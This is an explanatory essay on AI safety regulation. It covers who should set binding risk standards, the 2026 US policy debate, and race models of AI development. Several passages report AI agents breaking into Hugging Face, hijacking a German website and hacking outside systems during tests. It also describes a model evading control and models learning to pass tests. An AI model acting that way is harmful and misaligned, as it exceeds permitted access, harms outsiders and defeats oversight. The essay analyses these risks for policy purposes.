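# Whether only governments can set binding AI risk standards, and how performance-based regulation works

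## What a binding safety standard is

A binding safety standard is a requirement that applies to a company whether or not the company agrees to it, with a penalty for breach. In 2026 American politicians, campaigners and technology companies argued over whether the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems should face one. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and nineteen other organisations wrote to the Senate, asking it to let the government, not the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". A week earlier OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had supported mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a statement by its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff of California wants federal protocols and monitors for advanced models because he does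 not trust the industry to police itself, MeriTalk reported in October. President Donald Trump prefers voluntary commitments. In November he told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*.

The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* noted in September 2026 that Congress had not enacted a federal framework for AI. That was still true in early December, though several states have passed their own laws. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

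### Binding, voluntary and universal

A voluntary standard applies only to those who adopt it, and they may drop it. Politicians sometimes use "binding" more loosely. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that six technology executives signed an accord on AI safety at the White House in September, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord has no legal force, so it is a voluntary standard under the definitions used here.

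A standard is universal when it applies to every developer able to cause the harm in question. A universal baseline is the minimum level of safety that all of those developers must meet. It therefore has to be both binding and universal, whereas many rules are only one or the other.

A bank that buys access to an AI model can sign a contract requiring the developer to test each new version for a list of security flaws. The developer is free to refuse these terms, but once it has signed, a court can make it pay damages for breaking them. The contract is binding in the sense that the developer must still meet its terms after it no longer wants to. However, it binds only that developer, and a competitor that never dealt with the bank has no duty to run the tests. Statutes also have limited scope. A state law applies to companies with some connection to the state, and a national law is hard to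 apply to a laboratory abroad, which is why Lehane thinks compatible international standards will also be necessary.

The opposite case is a voluntary guideline that everyone follows. Almost every computer network uses the protocols that volunteer engineers publish through the Internet Engineering Task Force. There is no fine for ignoring these protocols, but networks use them because they could not otherwise exchange traffic with other networks. AI safety standards probably could not spread in the same way, because a developer that skips a test for dangerous biological knowledge still has a working model that customers will buy.

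A government can also bind a company by order, without having a standard. A standard is general, and companies can know it in advance. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to two of its systems for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had to comply, but neither it nor its competitors could have looked up beforehand which model capabilities would lead the government to intervene. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process and asked for a public framework in statute. They also worried that foreign customers might turn to Chinese models if they could lose access to American ones overnight.

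### The four tasks

Running a safety standard involves four tasks: deciding the acceptable level of risk, choosing the methods, checking compliance, and enforcing the standard. One body can do all four, but several usually share them.

Car exhaust limits are a familiar example. Under the European Union's Euro 6 standard, a new diesel car may emit no more than 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory test. The legislature set that limit, which reflects a judgement about how much harm to people's lungs is tolerable given the cost of cleaner engines. Engineers have no special authority on that question, but they do on methods, which the law leaves to them. One carmaker injects a urea solution into the exhaust, while another stores the gas in a catalyst and burns it off later. Testing organisations, many of them private companies designated by national authorities, then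 measure the emissions, and the national authority approves the car for sale or refuses. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency writes the limits under powers from Congress, manufacturers run most of the certification tests themselves, the agency repeats some of them in its own laboratory, and government lawyers take violators to court. People call both systems government regulation, though private firms do much of the work in each.

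The phrase "set by government" can refer to any of the four tasks, and much of the argument over AI depends on which one a speaker means. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories want the government to write the standards and to be able to enforce them. They also want mandatory, independent audits, but do not insist that the auditor be a public official. Lehane's position is closer to theirs than their distrust of his company would suggest. He wants governments to establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, independent assessors to examine the models, and the laboratories to work out monitoring practices among themselves as a complement to federal rules. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the standard the companies would write in practice, which neither text settles. The White House would leave nearly everything to industry. The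 accord provides for outside auditors but not for a common one appointed by the government, and it does not set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out.

Proposals in Congress divide the work in other ways. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a draft under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test their products. The government would do the checking, and developers would choose their own methods. But Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", and the acceptable level of risk depends on that word. If the statute left it undefined, a cabinet secretary or a judge would end up deciding the level case by case. Some lawmakers would also regulate methods, by requiring a "kill switch" that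 a company could use to stop its system after a breach. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists this among the ideas in circulation.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made a similar distinction before any of this reached Congress. It treated writing standards and ensuring compliance as separate building blocks. Experts from inside and outside industry would draft the standards, perhaps coordinated by a government body, and some standards could later become law. A supervisory authority with power to punish, or a licensing scheme, would ensure that developers complied. A third block, consisting of disclosure rules and whistleblower protections, would give regulators the information about development that they need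 for oversight. The paper called self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI in the United States. Anderljung and colleagues limited the term "frontier AI" to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition excludes narrow systems, even plainly dangerous ones. For example, researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The makers of such a tool know what it is for, and more targeted laws can deal with it, but the developer of a general-purpose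 model may not know what the model can do until long after training.

This is also why the definition includes the word "could". Tests and precautions have to start before anyone has established that a model is dangerous. As a first approximation, the white paper suggested looking at models trained with a very large amount of computation, around 10^26 arithmetic operations. It acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use and that it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous".

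Lehane would apply federal requirements only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and would exempt startups and small developers. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that critics close to the White House see self-interest in the leading companies' support for regulation, and argue that such rules would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. The exemption partly answers the objection about costs. But it is a problem for anyone who wants a universal baseline, because the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous does not rise as the frontier advances. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. DeepMind had a language model stronger than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it.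 Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones that anybody can download, to approach today's frontier. By then, a company two years behind the leaders would be able to cause the harm that prompted the rule, but a rule limited to the leading laboratories would not cover it.

These companies currently have safety frameworks, which are their own published policies on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. The practices proposed in the 2023 white paper give a fair idea of the contents. The developer assesses each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it, and has outside experts examine it too. The results determine whether the developer releases the model without restrictions, releases it with added safeguards, or doesn't release it. After release, the developer watches for new information and reassesses the model if it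 proves more capable than expected. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and according to Lehane it requires the company to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. For its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also required an evaluation before wider internal use and introduced monitoring of the model's full record of actions and reasoning.

A safety framework without legal backing is a voluntary standard, and the developer performs all four tasks. It decides what risk is unacceptable, chooses the safeguards, arranges the tests, and is the only party that can stop the project based on the results. Lehane concedes this when he writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules".

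*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports support in both parties for making such frameworks compulsory. How much that changes depends on the wording. A statute that only required each developer to have a framework and follow it would be binding, but companies would still be setting their own rules, because each would decide how much risk is acceptable.

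During a test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and OpenAI did not notice for roughly a week. Ten House members from both parties cited this in a letter to their leaders and concluded that the country cannot rely on companies' own testing and on the incident reports that companies select, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The incident shows that a leading developer's internal monitoring can fail, but it doesn't show whether an outside auditor would have noticed sooner.

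### Who bears the harm

Three main kinds of harm are at issue. A model might enable someone without training to design and make a biological or chemical weapon. It might find and exploit software weaknesses on a scale that defenders cannot match. Or its developer might lose control of it, even without a malicious user, so that it pursues an objective against people's intentions and evades their attempts to stop it. The companies do not dispute that these dangers need attention. OpenAI's public policy agenda, for example, includes cyber risks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

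In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models in use did not yet appear to have capabilities of this severity. The incidents of 2026 showed somewhat more dangerous capabilities. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and by September Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models hacking outside systems during tests, as The Standard reported. None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The worst outcomes remain forecasts, and Trump has called the fears a "hoax".

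These incidents were small, but they hurt outsiders. The operator of the German website had no part in OpenAI's research and no say in its precautions. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people other than those who make the decision or trade with them. When a chatbot gives a customer bad tax advice, the customer may complain or switch to a competitor, so the developer has a reason to fix it. But a person who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have used the model or owned a share in the company.

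Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to society. But if the developer is worth $500 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, because limited liability protects their other property. To them, the safeguard is worth at most $500 million. If they consider only their own money, they will reject it, even if the courts are certain to take everything the company has.

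Real companies do have some reasons to consider harm to outsiders. Their staff live in the same world as everyone else, lawsuits make them pay for some of the harm they cause, and Lehane argues that people will not adopt a technology they don't trust. These pressures work best when a harm is small enough for a company to pay for and easy to trace to its source, which may not be true of a pandemic or the loss of control over a model. Outsiders can also benefit from AI. If it speeds up the discovery of medicines, many people who never paid a developer will gain, so the right level of risk is not automatically zero. But a developer weighing its own profits against its own losses has no particular reason to choose the level of risk that everyone else would accept. Of the four tasks, deciding that level affects the interests of outsiders most directly.

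## The argument that only governments can bind every developer

The case for public authority begins with the people who would suffer the harm. It has four premises:

1. The harm falls on people who have not consented to the risk.
2. A baseline protects those people only if it covers every developer able to cause the harm, including the unwilling.
3. Only a body that can compel developers without their consent covers the unwilling.
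4. Of the bodies with that power, only public ones answer to the people who bear the risk.

Together the premises imply that only a public authority can supply a universal baseline over which the people at risk have some control.

Campaigners and researchers tend to defend one or two of the premises and assume the others. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its co-signatories stressed compulsion. They called the laboratories' voluntary commitments to transparency a step forward, but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI's list of six minimum conditions for a federal law, deals with accountability. ARI wants developers' knowledge to inform the rules, but the government to have the final authority to set and enforce them, because a company that might gain from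 weak oversight should not write its own rules.

Anderljung and colleagues argued mainly for rules that cover every developer and can be enforced. Capable models spread quickly, and to compel reluctant companies, the white paper proposed publishing the names of offenders, fining them, and in the worst cases shutting them out of the market. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss legitimacy most fully, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept. They call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define such limits, partly because the harm is an externality for the companies.

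### Consent

Most of the people at risk have not consented. Customers accept a chatbot's terms of service when they sign up, but hospital patients have not agreed to any risk from somebody else's AI agent shutting down the hospital's computers.

Imposing a risk without consent isn't necessarily wrong, because people endanger one another without permission all the time. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for consent, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had a veto. Governments don't obtain individual consent either. Someone who voted against a nuclear power station may still have to live downwind of it. Koessler and colleagues list consent as only one of several conditions that can make a risk acceptable. In other industries, a risk may also be acceptable because the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable or uses the best available technology.

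It is easier to defend the weaker principle that people exposed to a serious risk should have some say in how large that risk may be. Koessler and colleagues give public consultation as one way to do this, and cite the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted for power plants in 1983. AI developers implicitly decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they train or release a model. That decision involves judgements about the value of a human life, the interests of future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is thin.

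The same principle also protects people who would gain from AI. A patient whose cure arrives two years late because of a testing requirement has not consented to the delay. Lack of consent is therefore a reason to give the decision to somebody who has to consider both this patient and the patient in the hospital under attack, but it does not by itself justify strict limits.

### Partial coverage

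A handful of companies train the most capable models, so a standard that covered most of them might achieve a good deal. Suppose six companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a total risk of about 6%. If a safeguard cuts a company's risk by nine-tenths, the total falls to about 1.5% when five companies adopt it and to 0.6% when all six do. Covering five companies would therefore achieve more than four-fifths of the reduction that covering all six would.

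This calculation assumes that the company that refuses is no more dangerous than the rest, but a company that rejects one safeguard may well be careless in other ways. If its risk is 5%, the total risk starts at about 10% and falls only to 5.5% when the other five adopt the safeguard, compared with 1% when all six do.

The number of dangerous developers may not stay small, either. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals rest partly on the assumption that highly capable models will continue to need large resources. They would put more effort into regulating how people use the models and defending against dangerous uses if millions of people could build one. Copying a model is also much cheaper than training it. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make up the trained system. Within a week, users had posted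 them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Requiring better security from the original developers could slow this kind of spread, so a rule that covers a few companies can restrain many more people, though this advantage would shrink as other developers caught up.

The premise therefore holds for a universal baseline, but it overstates what protection requires. A standard that bound only the leading companies could be useful for several years, as could a voluntary one that they all followed. They might not all follow it, though, because a careful company may lose business to a competitor that avoids the expense.

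### Compulsion and its limits

Almost by definition, a body without the power to compel companies cannot cover one that refuses to take part. In the United States, developers can voluntarily submit new models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office. The think tank Third Way complains in *Check Before Launch* that developers can withdraw at any time.

Voluntary promises may have more force than this suggests. The signatories of September's White House accord promised internal controls and oversight by a committee of the board, as well as outside audits. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, could punish a company that made such promises in public and broke them. But a developer that never signed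 would not have deceived anyone, and one that had signed could presumably announce that it was leaving. Cato, a libertarian think tank that likes the arrangement's flexibility, also has doubts about how long opt-in rules can last. Some private bodies can also put pressure on unwilling companies, for example by refusing to insure them.

National governments have a similar problem abroad, where their inspectors have no authority, but they can control access to their own markets. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever its developer is based. A company would then gain little by moving abroad, because it would also have to give up its customers in that jurisdiction to escape the rules. The European Union's AI Act also covers developers anywhere in the world that place a model on the European market. Such rules can affect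 products sold elsewhere too, since a company may find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to maintain two versions of a product. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, or the California effect when the strict rule comes from that state. American developers have signed the code of practice that accompanies the European law, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents this as an example of international coordination.

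But restricting market access protects customers better than bystanders. A dirty diesel car harms Europeans' lungs only if it is driven in Europe, so banning its sale there prevents most of the damage. A cyberattack on a German hospital, however, can come from a country where the AI model used in it is legal. The American nuclear safety goals cover people within 50 miles of a plant, whereas Koessler and colleagues think limits on AI risk may have to count harm anywhere in the world.

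Some developers would lose little if a foreign government excluded them from its market. A military laboratory has no customers abroad, and a group that gives its model away has no sales to protect. In other cases, a ban on sales would come too late because the harm can happen before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and thieves can steal a model before its developer releases it. For reasons like these, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for developing a model as well as for releasing it. They compared development licences to the special certificates that American law requires for test flights of experimental aircraft.

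Governments could close these gaps only by agreement. In late September the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Less than two weeks later Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for common safety standards with allies and a secure line to China modelled on the Cold War "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A hotline could help both governments respond to a model that had escaped control, but it would not set a minimum level of safety for either country's developers.

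Unwilling states create the same problem internationally, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and many treaties let them leave. The United Nations Security Council can bind a state against its will, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. No existing body can therefore compel every developer in the world. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the leading countries could instead subsidise access to AI elsewhere in return for help in controlling its spread, as they have done with nuclear technology. National governments still come closest to universal coverage, because each can compel every company on its own territory and many foreign companies that want to sell there.

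### Accountability

Governments may not use their power to protect the people at risk. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and it does not require bribery. An agency that regulates frontier models has to understand them, and many of the people who understand them work for the developers. If officials depend on those companies for information, they may gradually adopt the companies' view of the problem. Anderljung and colleagues suggest precautions such as involving a wide range of interest groups, relying on independent experts, rotating officials between posts, and making them wait before taking industry jobs.

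Industry may already be influencing legislation in the American states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 with foreign rules and with the companies' own policies. The most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Capture would produce this pattern, but so would legislators sensibly preferring requirements that companies had already shown to be workable. The outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

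Elected politicians can misuse the power too. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI called the result a de facto licensing scheme. In its full proposal, published in August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. That month, Axios reported that the White House would keep its new framework for testing models secret. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders could not tell whether a company had passed on merit or through political connections, and that a refusal would raise the same suspicion.

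ARI and Cato disagree about mandatory standards, but both dislike official discretion that nobody can inspect. ARI proposes a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model, with penalties that do not depend on "political whims". A statute can also list the factors an agency must consider before it declares a capability dangerous, which is common in American administrative law. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that such limits would be enough for a licensing body. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology with so many uses, and that both the industry and opponents of AI would pressure the licensor. He does not think leaving the industry alone will work either.

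Governments sometimes decline to act. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order inviting developers to share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The order ruled out penalties and licences, but the White House still called off the signing ceremony on 21 May after objections from Silicon Valley, as Lee (2026) recounts in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*. An order on AI innovation and security did follow on 1 June, as Khan noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Elections can also reverse a policy. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, calls the Biden administration's approach fear-driven and praises Trump for rejecting it in favour of one that promotes innovation.

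When the federal government does nothing, other public bodies may act. Lenhart (2025), in *Do We Need a ‘NIST for the States’?*, called the states the country's de facto digital regulator, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI. An administration that declines to regulate may also be doing what its voters want. If voters understand the risks and elect a president who promises not to regulate AI, they have made the kind of choice that, under this argument, is theirs to make. Secrecy is a more serious problem, because voters cannot judge a test without knowing what a model had to do to pass. Foreigners, children and future generations have no vote, although a decision made in Washington may affect them as much as American adults.

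So public bodies do not answer to everyone who bears the risk. Koessler and colleagues claim only that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, which is easier to defend. A captured agency may decide no better than a company would, but citizens can challenge it through elections, courts and public consultations. They have much less influence over a company's board. Koessler and colleagues still think companies should define risk thresholds where regulators have not, since otherwise there would be no explicit limit.

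### Who should write the content

Even if only governments can make standards binding, someone else could write them. Norwegian petroleum regulations, for example, require each operator to set its own risk acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental damage, and to take further measures if an installation does not meet the criteria.

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, object to this practice. They use expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Because an oil spill is an externality, a company and the public could agree on its probability and still prefer different limits. Abrahamsen and Aven conclude that criteria written by industry would not generally serve society, and that the authorities should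 write any criteria that are used. Norway has continued to debate the matter. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, published by Havtil, the country's petroleum safety regulator, sets out four approaches, including improving the current system and extending the regulatory requirements.

This reasoning supports having officials set the acceptable level of risk, but it gives them no special claim to choose the methods. A company that has to meet a fixed limit has good reason to find the cheapest way to meet it, and usually knows its own equipment best. European product-safety law has divided the work similarly since the 1980s. For example, legislation might require a product to be "sufficiently robust", while technical standards specify what that means. The division is imperfect, because whoever defines "sufficiently robust" also decides part of the acceptable level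 of risk.

A government's power to compel developers is therefore a reason for it to decide how much risk is acceptable, but not for it to write every technical requirement. This is compatible with ARI's condition that developers should not set the standards "alone" and with the drafting process that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, in which developers would test possible practices first.

### Expertise and speed

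Officials know less than developers about how frontier models work, and a regulator that cannot follow a company's technical argument is likely to defer to that company. Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for it to assess models reliably and systematically, and says observers across the political spectrum agree that the office is understaffed.

Companies lack important information too. Koessler and colleagues point out that a developer knows what its models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about society's vulnerabilities and about the number, abilities and motives of malicious actors. For example, a sound estimate of the risk that a model will help someone make a pathogen depends on how much help the model gives, which the company can measure, and on how many groups are trying to make one, which it cannot easily find out.

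Technical institutes let a government build expertise before it writes binding rules. CAISI has voluntary agreements with most frontier companies to test their models before launch, and an opinion article in the Washington Examiner cites these agreements as evidence that a licensing system is unnecessary. American developers also work with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Public bodies can therefore do some of the technical work, but the companies still decide how much access to grant. Cantwell would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need. More money would also help the institutes, but they have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies, which can pay far more.

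Legislatures are slow, and developers release new models every few months. An opinion article, Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026), proposes that Congress set lasting principles and direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, to develop the testing methods. Congress could go further and delegate rule-making. A statute would then set the goal and the limits of an agency's authority, and the agency would write the detailed requirements and could amend them without a new act of Congress. Changing a rule this way is faster than passing a law but still takes time, because American agencies normally have to publish a draft and consider public comments first.

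Anderljung and colleagues worried that early rules could lock in requirements before anyone understood the technology well, and that excessive burdens could hold back research on making AI safer. Their main remedy was regular revision by people with technical knowledge. Some revision could be automatic. For example, if a rule applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a formula could lower that threshold as newer models achieve more with less computation.

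A legally required test may be useless within a year because developers have found a better one or models have learned to pass it, but a limit on the acceptable chance of causing an epidemic does not need rewriting whenever a company releases a new model. The objection that governments move too slowly is therefore a stronger reason to keep legislators from prescribing methods than to keep them from setting the acceptable level of risk.

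### The case for voluntary guidance

Some critics want the government to contribute its technical knowledge without compelling anyone. *Radical Optionality* cites the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who defends "permissionless innovation", under which the government would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. It also observes that governments have often struggled to regulate new technologies in a way that does more good than harm.

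NIST's work is the best example for this side. Cantwell's plan would have the agency develop standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, and would call on independent auditors to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before release. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) praises NIST's existing guidance because it is voluntary, developed with industry, continuously revised and widely adopted by companies. But he does want a single federal statute to replace the patchwork of state laws.

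These strengths probably depend on one another. Engineers may speak more openly about a product's weaknesses to an agency that cannot fine their employer. NIST can publish imperfect guidance because nobody breaks the law by departing from it, and it can correct the text when better evidence appears. If the guidance became binding, companies would have more reason to send lawyers to the drafting meetings. Each revision would probably need a formal procedure, so the binding version might be more out of date than the voluntary one it replaced.

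But wide adoption shows only that many companies find the guidance worth following, and a universal baseline must also cover companies that find it too expensive. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. It recommends that companies define their "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues found that it offers little help with this, so two developers could both follow the framework and accept very different chances of a catastrophe.

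Voluntary guidance can also become binding later. The Federation of American Scientists recommends this route for AI and cites NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as a precedent. NIST wrote the framework under a 2013 presidential order and published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for managing risk. In 2017 another order required federal agencies to use it. Because that order applied to government agencies, it is weak evidence that the same method would work on unwilling companies. Companies that expect guidance to become law also have a reason to fight over its wording from the start.

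## Why voluntary standards can penalise careful developers

A developer that voluntarily adopts a costly safeguard pays for it alone, while competitors without it can release their models sooner. Senator Schiff made this point at a technology summit in October, where MeriTalk reported him saying that AI companies face "a collective action problem" and that profit makes it worse. In such a problem, all the companies would be better off if they all took a precaution, but each does better by leaving it out, which can happen even when nobody running them is reckless.

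### An example with two firms

Take an invented example in which two firms sell AI models. Each earns 10 a year, and safety work costs 3. A firm that skimps on safety while its rival is careful takes 4 of the rival's revenue. Skimping also makes an accident more likely, and an accident at either firm would bring lawsuits and political trouble for both. Each firm that skimps therefore costs both firms an expected loss, L. If L is 2, the firms earn the following amounts:

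| | Firm B is careful | Firm B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 1, B gets 12 |
| **Firm A skimps** | A gets 12, B gets 1 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B is careful, A gets 12 by skimping and 7 by being careful. If B skimps, A gets 6 by skimping and 1 by being careful. Either way A gains 5 by skimping, and the same is true of B. So both skimp and get 6 each, although they would each get 7 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

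An expected penalty of more than 5 for skimping would reverse the result. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if inspectors catch only half of the firms that skimp, the fine must exceed 10, which is a year's revenue. Under such a rule, both firms would be careful, pay no fine and earn 7 instead of 6. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation that requires precautions it declines to adopt on its own.

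The dilemma exists only when L is between 1.5 and 7. Skimping saves a firm 3 in costs and leaves its revenue 4 higher than care would, but it also costs the firm L, so the net gain is 7 − L. If L is above 7, care is more profitable even without a rule, whether or not the rival skimps. If L is below 1.5, the firms earn more when both skimp than when both are careful, so they have no reason to want a standard. However, L excludes harm to outsiders, so a level of care that suits both firms may still be too low for everyone else.

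Real competitors also face this choice repeatedly, so each firm could promise to be careful as long as the other is, and to skimp permanently if the other skimps. A firm that broke this promise would get 12 in the first year and 6 a year afterwards, instead of 7 every year. Keeping the promise is more profitable if the firm values next year's income at five-sixths (about 83%) or more of this year's. If the rival needs two years to notice a breach, the firm that skimps gets 12 twice, and the threshold rises to about 91%. In principle, then, patient firms can sustain a voluntary standard if they can see what their rivals are doing.

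### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

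Suppose n teams compete and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to one-half and μ stays at 1, the chance with two teams is zero.

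Enmity works roughly like the 4 that a skimping firm takes from its rival in the two-firm example, since both make coming second worse. But teams in this model can choose how much safety to keep, and they usually keep some because a disaster would hurt the winner too. The model also shows why a very large shared loss may not be enough to make competitors careful. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, but when enmity (e) is 1, a team also ends up with nothing if a rival succeeds, so it will accept a great deal of risk to win.

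*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm gets too far ahead of it, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome among the strategies the paper mainly considers. When it is high, unlimited racing is no longer stable, and the firms can advance at the same rate as safety knowledge. In between, either outcome is possible, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. This resembles the range of values of L above, except that in the middle range restraint can also last if both firms expect it.

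The two models lead to different conclusions about openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. In the two-team case above, for example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from one-half to two-thirds. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm with a hidden model can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. The results probably differ because of timing. Firms that interact repeatedly can use the information to detect cheating, while teams that choose only once can use it only to decide how hard to race.

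Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model a race among three laboratories. Whoever finishes first is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the stake of all three. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses the best human experts in every field. When the laboratories race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 6%.

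The 75% comes from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the competition to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparisons within the model are more useful. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than a common rule would bring. The effect of a common rule also depends on what it covers. If every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, because the laboratories respond to the extra safety by racing faster.

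Some critics think these models use the wrong payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits and overlook the dangers to the racer, including that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-firm example, this would mean that L is already larger than the cost of safety plus the revenue at stake. If so, the companies need to understand their own interests better, and a penalty would add little.

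### What buyers can see

Careful developers can lose business when customers will not pay extra for care. A bank comparing two models can measure their price, speed and accuracy much more easily than it can find out how thoroughly each developer tested for dangerous knowledge. If buyers cannot tell the difference, they will pay the same for both, and the careful developer cannot recover what it spent on extra testing. George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. Buyers who cannot recognise a good car will offer only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling them.

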